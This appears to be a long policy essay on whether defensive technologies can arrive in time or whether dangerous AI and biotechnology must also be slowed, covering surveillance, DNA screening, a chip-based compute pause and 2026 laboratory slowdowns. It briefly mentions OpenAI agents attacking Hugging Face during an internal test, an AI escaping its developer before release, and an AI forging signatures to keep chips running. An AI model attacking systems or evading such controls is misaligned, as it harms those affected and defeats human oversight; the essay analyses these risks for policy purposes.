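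Missile defences can be dangerous before they are built. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a leading power might attack early if it expected its rivals to develop effective missile defences, because it would soon lose its advantage. They also expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. About five years passed between Kosygin's objection to missile defences and the superpowers' treaty limiting them. At ten times the pace, the technological change of those five years would take six months.

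One reply is that a country can share its defences. President Reagan offered to do so in the 1980s, when he wanted to build a much larger shield. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, didn't believe him, and pointed out that the United States wouldn't even share its milking machines. The United States left the treaty in 2002, saying it needed protection from terrorists and smaller hostile states. Russia has since developed weapons designed to evade missile defences, but neither country has attacked the other. This is only slightly reassuring, because the main American system has had only a few dozen interceptors for long-range missiles, far too few to stop a large Russian attack.

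Sharing works better for air filters and respirators because other countries can buy or copy them cheaply. A secret vaccine could make matters worse, as a missile shield can, because a government that had vaccinated only its own people would have less to fear from releasing a pathogen.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist there who worked on anthrax vaccines, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a review by the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence supported a link to the flask but didn't prove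 it.

If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the material for the country's deadliest biological attack came from a programme meant to protect Americans. The government responded to the letters by spending much more on biodefence, which gave more people in more laboratories access to dangerous pathogens. If each person with access had a 1-in-100,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, the annual chance that at least one would do so would be 0.5% with 500 people and 9.5% with 10,000.

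Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, but other pathogens do. An influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to one from about 1950, and many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Buterin writes in *d/acc* that Covid may have come from government-funded research that made viruses more dangerous to study them. Scientists still disagree about whether it did.

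Defensive research can also help attackers. In 2011 two groups altered a bird flu virus so it could spread between ferrets through the air. They argued that knowing which mutations allowed this would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature, while critics feared the same knowledge would help someone make one.

Laboratories can vet their staff, keep fewer stocks and limit what they publish. These precautions reduce the danger but can't remove it, because scientists have to test an anthrax vaccine on animals exposed to anthrax. Air filters don't pose this problem, because engineers can test them with harmless particles. The anthrax case is therefore a good reason to limit the number of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, but it doesn't count against most of the measures Esvelt recommends.

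### Taking more risks behind a shield

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives saved. Later studies of seat-belt laws mostly found a small effect of this kind or none, so the laws did save lives.

Flood defences are a more worrying example. A wall along a river stops ordinary floods, so people build more houses behind it, and eventually a larger flood comes over the top. Suppose a flood destroys 100 houses once every ten years. A wall reduces this to once a century, but people then build until there are 2,000 houses. The average loss doubles from 10 houses a year to 20, and the worst flood destroys 2,000 houses instead of 100.

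In general, if a defence stops a share s of the harmful events, extra risk-taking makes people worse off on average only if it multiplies their exposure by more than:

1/(1 − s)

The limit is tenfold for a defence that stops 90% of events, as in the flood example, but only twofold for one that stops half. The greatest danger comes from a weak defence that people believe is strong, because they may behave as if the limit were tenfold when it is twofold.

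States may do something similar. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the next year Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Some analysts think Pakistan's leaders took the risk because they expected their nuclear weapons to deter a full-scale Indian response. It is hard to be sure, because the two countries had also fought over Kashmir before either had tested a bomb.

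The usual answer is to tell people how limited their protection is, or to regulate what they do behind it, as when a city forbids building on a flood plain. This should work where accidents are frequent enough to show how good the protection is. It is less likely to work for pandemics or AI, where people might discover a weakness only during a catastrophe. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had fewer safeguards than its public products and were supposed to be isolated. Nobody has shown that OpenAI relaxed the other safeguards because it trusted the isolation, but a developer could easily make that mistake.

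### A promise instead of restraint

When studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies promoted cigarettes with filters. Many smokers switched to these instead of quitting, although the filters gave them little or no protection. For several years, the filters in one brand, Kent, contained asbestos.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, see a similar gap in writing on existential risk. They point out that the philosopher Toby Ord considers AI the biggest risk of the next hundred years, yet recommends research on making it safe instead of delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. In their view, nobody has properly explained why speeding up some technologies and slowing others would be easier than a ban. They cite weather modification as a case where restraint seems to have worked. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during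 the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, but a 1976 international convention appears to have curtailed further research. However, armies may have found the technique easy to give up because it wasn't very useful.

Supporters of defence can reply that they want both. Sandbrink and colleagues include delay in their approach, and Buterin accepts a temporary cut in computing power as a last resort. But whether this answers the objection depends on whether the defence actually arrives. Suppose that a danger carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, that a ban would remove 80% of the risk, and that governments have a 40% chance of agreeing on one. The overall risk is then 6.8%. Now suppose that the promise of a defence halves the chance of a ban:

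| | Chance of a ban | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| No defence promised | 40% | 6.8% |
| Defence promised, and it halves the risk | 20% | 4.2% |
| Defence promised, but it never arrives | 20% | 8.4% |

On these made-up numbers, the promise is worth making if the defence has at least a 38% chance of arriving. Companies that profit from a technology have a reason to exaggerate that chance. Governments could protect themselves by deciding in advance what restrictions they will impose if a defence isn't ready by a certain date.

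### The high-tech panopticon

Some defences rely on monitoring. Laboratories sequence wastewater, suppliers check DNA orders, and AI companies read their agents' messages. Bostrom described an extreme form of monitoring in a thought experiment called the "high-tech panopticon", named after a prison design in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate images, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers.

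Bostrom estimated that using AI to monitor everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, or $1.15 trillion a year for today's population. Staffing wouldn't be an obstacle either. If the AI wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, there would be 820,000 false alarms to check. About 26,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could check them all, spending 15 minutes on each.

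The attackers the system misses are a bigger problem. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which means over 8,200 people today. If they all tried and the system stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would still succeed. That might be tolerable if each could destroy a city, but not if each could kill billions.

Bostrom presents the danger of a vulnerable world as one reason for building such a surveillance system, which other reasons might outweigh. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who knew they were always being recorded might also become more timid and conventional. He says little about these drawbacks only because he thinks they are already well known. He also accepts that watching citizens doesn't stop governments from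 attacking one another, and could make such attacks worse. The bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their own people.

Cremer and Kemp think these reservations don't go far enough, since Bostrom's paper also lists policy implications that an aspiring autocrat could use. They find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, though this is only weak evidence about a far more intrusive system. Their evidence about emergency powers is more relevant. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where leaders had used more emergency powers, even after the researchers adjusted for the size and severity of the disaster. The study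 provides no evidence that these powers save lives, though it doesn't prove that they caused the deaths.

### Is a global surveillance state safer?

Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. Some of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that governments inflicted on their own people. A world state would have to hold on to power to do its job, so it would have a reason to crush dissent, find scapegoats and suppress inventions that might strengthen its opponents. Tabarrok expects at least 15% of the world's population to resent it strongly. If the state killed that many people, that would count as devastation by Bostrom's own definition.

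It would also need powerful AI, and perhaps nuclear weapons, to enforce its rules. Tabarrok doubts that it would use them for everyone's benefit, since existing governments often fail to solve domestic problems even when they have the power to. Many subsidise fossil fuels, for example, despite the damage these fuels do.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that future tyrannies may last longer than past ones. Dictators have always relied on human supporters, who could desert them. A ruler with an automated army could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and use it to replace any system that changed. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that better surveillance could help expose bioterrorists and people plotting a coup.

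Tabarrok's argument makes the panopticon much less attractive, but it doesn't settle whether a world state would reduce the overall danger. If the danger without a world state is 1% a year, and the state would cut it to 0.1%, the state is worth having only if it adds less than 0.9% a year in new danger. Neither Tabarrok nor Bostrom can reliably estimate that added danger. Tabarrok accepts that more modest international policing, such as monitoring nuclear weapons, could bring large benefits without a world state.

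### Protection without a central watcher

In *d/acc*, Buterin describes an alternative through a story set in 2042. A dangerous virus appears, and people download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Thousands of these testers share their readings anonymously. Most people change nothing, because filters and ventilation already protect them. About 60% put on a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak disappears within two months without anyone being forced to do anything.

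Decentralised protection works in this story because each person who uses it benefits directly. It also avoids the kind of compulsion that Buterin thinks caused a lasting political backlash during Covid. But it wouldn't detect somebody making the virus at home. Buterin's answer to Bostrom is therefore to limit the damage after an attack, and this fails if the attacker has a weapon that filters, masks and tests can't stop.

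Stopping such an attacker beforehand takes some central monitoring, and encrypted DNA screening is the kind that Nielsen favours. A simple version works as follows, using only the remainders left after division by 23:

1. A supplier turns the DNA sequence in an order into a number, say 2.
2. It raises this to a secret power, 3, and sends the result, 8, to the screening service.
3. The service raises 8 to its own secret power, 5, which leaves 16, and sends that back.
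4. The supplier raises 16 to the fourth power, which undoes its own secret step and leaves 9.

The service's code for the original number is also 9, because 2⁵ is 32, which leaves 9. The supplier can now look for 9 in a list of dangerous sequences that the service has coded in the same way. The service never sees the order, and the supplier can't read the list. Real systems use far larger numbers, so neither side can work out the other's secret by trial and error.

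Nielsen also mentions nuclear inspections. Researchers have designed a test in which inspectors fire neutrons through a warhead to check that it is genuine. The warhead's owner first loads each detector with a hidden count. The owner loads 700 where a genuine warhead should add 300, and 550 where it should add 450. If the warhead is genuine, every detector then reads 1,000, which reveals nothing about the warhead's design. To stop the owner from cheating, inspectors randomly choose which set of detectors to use on this warhead and which to use on a warhead they already know is genuine.

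Methods like these protect secrets, but they don't prevent misuse of the list. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check customers' photographs against a coded list of known images of child abuse. Critics objected that governments could demand that Apple add other images, such as political ones, and that customers wouldn't be able to tell. Apple later dropped the plan. A DNA list is less open to political abuse, but somebody still has to decide what goes on it, and outsiders can't easily check it when it's encrypted.

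### Who decides what counts as protective?

This question is central to Cremer and Kemp's criticism. They doubt that anyone can tell, years before a technology exists, whether it will make the world safer. They also think the wrong people are trying to predict this. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of the money has come from very rich donors, including Buterin. Many of the researchers want to develop technology as far as possible, an ambition most people may not share. An enthusiast for human enhancement would see slower progress as a danger, while others would see it as a precaution.

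They want citizens' assemblies and surveys to decide which risks are acceptable, and a wider range of people to study them. They cite theoretical work in which diverse groups solve problems better than groups of more able but similar people. They also argue that citizens tend to be more cautious than their governments, and that democracies are better at preventing famine.

One possible reply is that some cases need no difficult forecast, since hardly anyone would call an air filter dangerous. Another is that the bans Cremer and Kemp favour also require somebody to decide which technologies are harmful. An assembly also can't openly discuss details that would help an attacker. Finally, voters aren't always a safeguard against surveillance. Bostrom expects that the public would demand something like the panopticon if a few cities were destroyed.

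These replies work better for technical questions than for questions of value. Engineers can measure how well a filter works, but their expertise doesn't help them decide how much privacy people should give up for a given reduction in risk. An assembly could decide that without knowing how to make a pathogen, as long as it did so before an emergency.

### Telling safer defences from riskier ones

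Buterin judges a tool by whether it works better for protection than for destruction, and whether it keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge. The cases above suggest also considering whether the work creates a new danger and what happens if the defence fails.

| Defence | Could it help its owner attack? | Does the work create a new danger? | What could the wrong owner do? | What if it fails? |
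|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air filters | Hardly | No | Very little | More people fall ill, but masks and tests still help |
| Missile defence | Yes, by blocking retaliation | It may provoke an early strike | Start a war | People find out during a nuclear attack |
| Vaccine research on live pathogens | Possibly, if only one side has the vaccine | Yes, through leaks or theft | Make a weapon | People need other protection |
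| AI that finds software flaws | Yes | Yes, a list of flaws nobody has repaired | Break into other people's computers | Attackers may find the flaws first |
| Encrypted DNA screening | No | A little, since it needs a list of dangers | Block harmless orders | An attacker may get dangerous DNA |
| Universal surveillance | Yes, against its own citizens | Yes, recordings that others could steal | Crush all opposition | One missed attacker may be enough |

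A defence that does badly on one test may still be worth having if people can fix the weakness. Governments can share vaccines and limit the number of laboratories, and AI companies can repair flaws before disclosing them. Universal surveillance is much harder to fix, because the recordings that would expose an attacker would also expose anyone organising against the government.

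## Can defences be built in time, or must dangerous technology be slowed as well?

Even a defence with no dangerous side effects is useless if it arrives too late. Buterin's critics in the AI safety community thought most of the defences he wanted would not be ready in time. When he replied to them in January 2025, they were forecasting AI with general human-level ability in early 2028 and superintelligence in early 2031. They therefore wanted governments to slow dangerous work as well as speed up protection.

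Others expect to have much longer. Buterin wrote in *d/acc* that superintelligence might take five years or fifty. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. A plan that suits one of these timetables could be far too slow or needlessly burdensome on another.

Buterin preferred legal liability to rules about particular kinds of AI, because such rules go out of date. For example, a 2024 California bill would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then trained a model similar in quality to the best for about $6 million, far below that threshold. Buterin also proposed a way to stop most of the world's AI hardware in case liability proved too weak.

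### A pause button for computing power

One proposal would make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years, using AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies sign an authorisation each week. Manufacturers would build a secure component for this into every industrial AI chip, and at least one of the three bodies would have to be independent of any military. Because the same signatures would cover every chip, the bodies couldn't exempt a favoured company or army.

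Developers would hardly notice the system until a crisis came. Buterin would exclude consumer devices, and he expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending it to them.

Any one of the three bodies could start a pause by withholding its signature, and a company or AI system that wanted to keep the chips running would have to forge or steal any missing signature. But giving each body this power makes a mistaken pause more likely. If each body had a 2% chance per year of wrongly withholding its signature, the chips would stop by mistake in about 6% of years (1 − 0.98³).

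The delay from a cut in computing power depends on how fast developers are otherwise adding it. If their supply grows fourfold a year, a 90% cut sets them back about 1.7 years and a 99% cut about 3.3 years. A cut would also reduce the number of copies of existing models that could run, which Buterin thinks could decide a fast-moving struggle between people and a runaway AI system.

The main weakness is that chips already in use don't have the component. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year and every new chip has the component from now on, the three bodies could switch off half of the total after one year, 90% after 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6 years. The pause button might therefore miss the deadline it was designed for.

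Governments could also cheat, and Buterin thinks a superintelligence disaster would most likely come from a military. A state that made its own chips could leave the component out, so the scheme depends on verification. Even if everyone complied, the pause would be a stopgap. Buterin expects laptops to trail supercomputers by about five years.

### Why limits on AI wear out

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that falling costs weaken most other restrictions on AI too. In 2020 the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a model that cost $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. Governments can supervise a few large developers, but supervising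 everyone with $1 million to spend would be impractical and intrusive.

Bernardi and colleagues add that restrictions often block good uses along with bad ones. A model that refuses questions about viruses is less useful to students and vaccine researchers as well as to terrorists.

People can also make a model more capable after its developer has tested it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this: letting the model compute for longer, connecting it to better tools, and giving it data that the developer never had. A DeepSeek model, for example, beat a generally stronger Google model on several tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. A rule that covers only training would miss these gains, whereas Buterin's cut would also reduce the computing power available for running models. Goemans and colleagues accept that controlling models at or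 near the frontier still matters, since the most impressive results of this kind have come from them, but they want other measures too.

Bernardi and colleagues' alternative is adaptation, which means reducing the harm a capability does once it exists and has spread. They divide the measures into three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful use more difficult or more costly for the person attempting it. Defence stops the attempt from doing its first damage, and remedy limits the consequences of that damage. Two of their examples show how the measures differ:

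| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to attack a power grid | Countries cooperate to find and prosecute attackers | Grid operators use AI to find and repair flaws | Hospitals keep backup power, and cities practise restarting the grid |
| Institutions hand important decisions to AI until people lose control | Regulators limit automation until systems have proved trustworthy | People must approve the most serious decisions | Governments remove harmful AI systems from positions of power |

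Adaptation is a continuous process of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. Bernardi and his co-authors acknowledge that this can be slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Late action still saved many lives because smoking harms people gradually, but some damage from AI could be permanent.

### The adaptation buffer

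A new AI capability usually appears first in a few expensive models and spreads later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use it to prepare because they know what attackers will soon be able to do.

Toner distinguishes restricting the most advanced AI from restricting any AI that reaches a fixed level of ability. Governments may be able to track the most advanced systems, because these need enormous computing clusters. Helping a novice make smallpox takes a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of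 uranium.

She suggests that companies could lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous capability, and that researchers could lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. Open-weight models have recently matched the cyber abilities of closed ones after four to seven months. If researchers could reliably predict a capability a year before it first appeared, defenders would have 16 to 19 months to prepare.

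Forecasts can be wrong, however. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues then found that models from that year gave novices no clear benefit. Such a false alarm does little harm if the response is to stockpile respirators, but much more if it is to ban a useful product.

Toner is not optimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also limits her argument to deliberate misuse. People have long experience of adapting to tools that criminals can use, but no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. An AI system might also escape from its developer before release, which would leave no buffer.

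### Resilience or a halt?

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor favour resilience over restriction more strongly than Toner does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was workable only because bombs need material that is hard to obtain. AI needs no such material, so governments trying to keep a capability from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, license releases and perhaps control what researchers publish. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls.

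Kapoor and Narayanan point to the history of computer security. When worms began spreading through the internet, people responded with better browsers, faster updates and rewards for reporting flaws, rather than limits on who could own a computer. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders now rely on them. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Although the internet recovered, a society might not recover from a similar period in which attackers used pathogens.

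Their expectation that AI will spread slowly through the economy is less reassuring about defence than about jobs. As they acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites research in which 88% of organisations used AI somewhere in 2025, but the use of AI agents was below 10% in almost every business function. If defence depends on organisations such as hospitals, which do have to change how they work to adopt new tools, slow adoption widens the gap between attackers and defenders.

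People who favour a halt think no amount of resilience would be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends that governments build an "off switch" for dangerous AI work and then agree to stop that work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. They think people could not learn from a first failure or block attacks they are unable to imagine.

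The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan write mainly about people who misuse AI, and a defence that stops most of their attacks is valuable. Yudkowsky and Soares write about an opponent that needs to succeed only once. But the two sides also disagree about whether a halt could last. As training came to need less computing power, a halt would have to cover smaller and smaller computers. Its supporters could slow that trend by also stopping research into more efficient training, which is the kind of control over science that Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

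The two sides agree more about short delays. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they regard chip export controls as a modest measure. They think governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies, legislators and local bodies to work together, while a president can restrict a few companies by order.

### Can anyone measure readiness?

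A government that relies on resilience needs to know how much it has. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring three things:

- Vulnerability: conditions that expose a country to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services or a weak health system.
- Coping capacity: what it can use in the first days of a crisis, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine.
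- Adaptive capacity: longer-term measures that reduce the danger, such as screening DNA orders and training security specialists.

They tried the framework on Australia and found several areas for improvement, including medical stockpiles, checks on purchases of chemical and biological materials, and the government's own computer security. But they couldn't tell whether the country was adequately prepared, because nobody has defined adequate preparation. Some of the measures they suggest are also indirect, such as estimating the supply of security professionals from the number of people who use GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

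For biological threats they relied partly on the Global Health Security Index. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States first for preparedness and Britain second, but both later had more Covid deaths per head than many lower-ranked countries. The index measured plans and laboratories better than it predicted how well leaders would use them.

A high overall score can also hide one fatal weakness. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work.

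Timed drills would be more informative. Officials could measure how many days hospitals take to install an urgent update, or how long it takes to get respirators to the staff of every power station. They could then compare the result with the length of the buffer. If updates take nine months to reach most hospitals and attackers will have a new tool in six, the country isn't ready, even if it has a high score.

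### The laboratories slow down

In 2026 the companies building the most advanced AI began to slow parts of their own work. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training on models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks, during which the company strengthened its research systems and expanded monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. "We temporarily slowed the pace of scaling," the company wrote, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

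The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI capabilities were advancing faster than people's ability to understand and control them. He wanted the industry to slow down enough for safety research and independent testing to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea within hours.

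Amodei followed this on 30 November with a second essay and a delay at Anthropic. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company now required a higher standard of safety than it had reached. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for only some of the delay. Amodei promised to extend the delay if security was still inadequate in January.

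He also wants a federal law, because he doesn't think voluntary measures will bind everyone. Companies would have to assess the risks before each training run and before release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one. Independent experts would work inside each company with the same access as its staff. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours, proposing flexible limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence.

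Critics suspect that a slowdown suits the companies financially. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, says that most business customers don't use the newest models. The laboratories can therefore earn more by selling what they already have, and new rules might also hurt their cheaper competitors. According to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it on serving paying customers. A delay can still be useful even if companies profit from it, but the pauses so far don't show what a company would do if safety were expensive.

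President Trump has refused to slow AI, so Amodei's law is unlikely for now. A common argument against slowing is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also wait longer to copy it. The article concludes that the United States could probably slow down somewhat without losing its lead, though direct limits on American computing power would reduce that lead.

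Holding back releases would lengthen Toner's buffer, but it wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's internal tests, so a rule about release dates wouldn't have stopped them.

### Which defences could be ready?

Few defences come with a published timetable, but we can estimate some of the build times from present rates. In the 164 days between 22 May and 2 November, open-source maintainers patched 532 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. At that rate they would need until August 2030 to clear the 4,458 still outstanding. The other estimates below start in January 2027:

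| Task | Assumption | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the flaws Anthropic has already reported | Repairs continue at the 2026 rate and no new reports arrive | August 2030 |
| Fit pause components to 90% of AI computing power | The total doubles every year and all new chips comply | Spring 2030 |
| Improve the air in half of all buildings | A code covers only new buildings, which replace 2% of the stock each year | About 2061 |

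None of these would be finished by early 2028. The first two might just be ready by early 2031, and the third would take decades. Even the estimate for the first is optimistic, since new reports arrived more than six times as fast as repairs in that period. Bengio and colleagues add that securing the supply chains and buildings behind advanced AI would probably take years.

How soon a defence can be ready depends on the method used as well as the defence itself. If AI-written patches made repairs four times as fast, maintainers could clear the present backlog by October 2027. Cities can clean indoor air without waiting for new buildings, because better filters fit many existing ventilation systems and portable ones work in most rooms. Respirators require factories and money, but no construction in people's homes. If time is short, it makes sense to start with measures like these and rebuild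 later.

A pause helps if people keep building defences while it lasts. Suppose that a defence needs four more years of work and a dangerous capability will arrive in one. The window of vulnerability is then three years, and at a hazard of 5% a year the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 14%. Delaying the capability by two years changes this by an amount that depends on how much work gets done in the meantime:

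| Pace of defensive work during a two-year pause | Window left | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Half the normal pace | 2 years | 9.5% |
| Normal | 1 year | 4.9% |
| Double | None | None from this window |

The first row could well apply to Buterin's pause, because defenders increasingly use AI to find flaws and design vaccines, and a 90% cut in computing power would take away much of that help. A delay to new training runs would still leave defenders with the models they already have.

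The last row is closer to what Buterin hopes for. He claims that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. The speed-up for Covid vaccines was much smaller. The fastest previous new vaccine had taken about four years, and the first Covid vaccine received emergency authorisation in 326 days, between four and five times as fast. That effort was also a response to a pandemic, whereas during a pause people would have to work as hard against a disaster that hadn't happened. Anthropic has moved engineers to safety work during its delay, which protects its own models but won't update hospital computers or clean the air people breathe.
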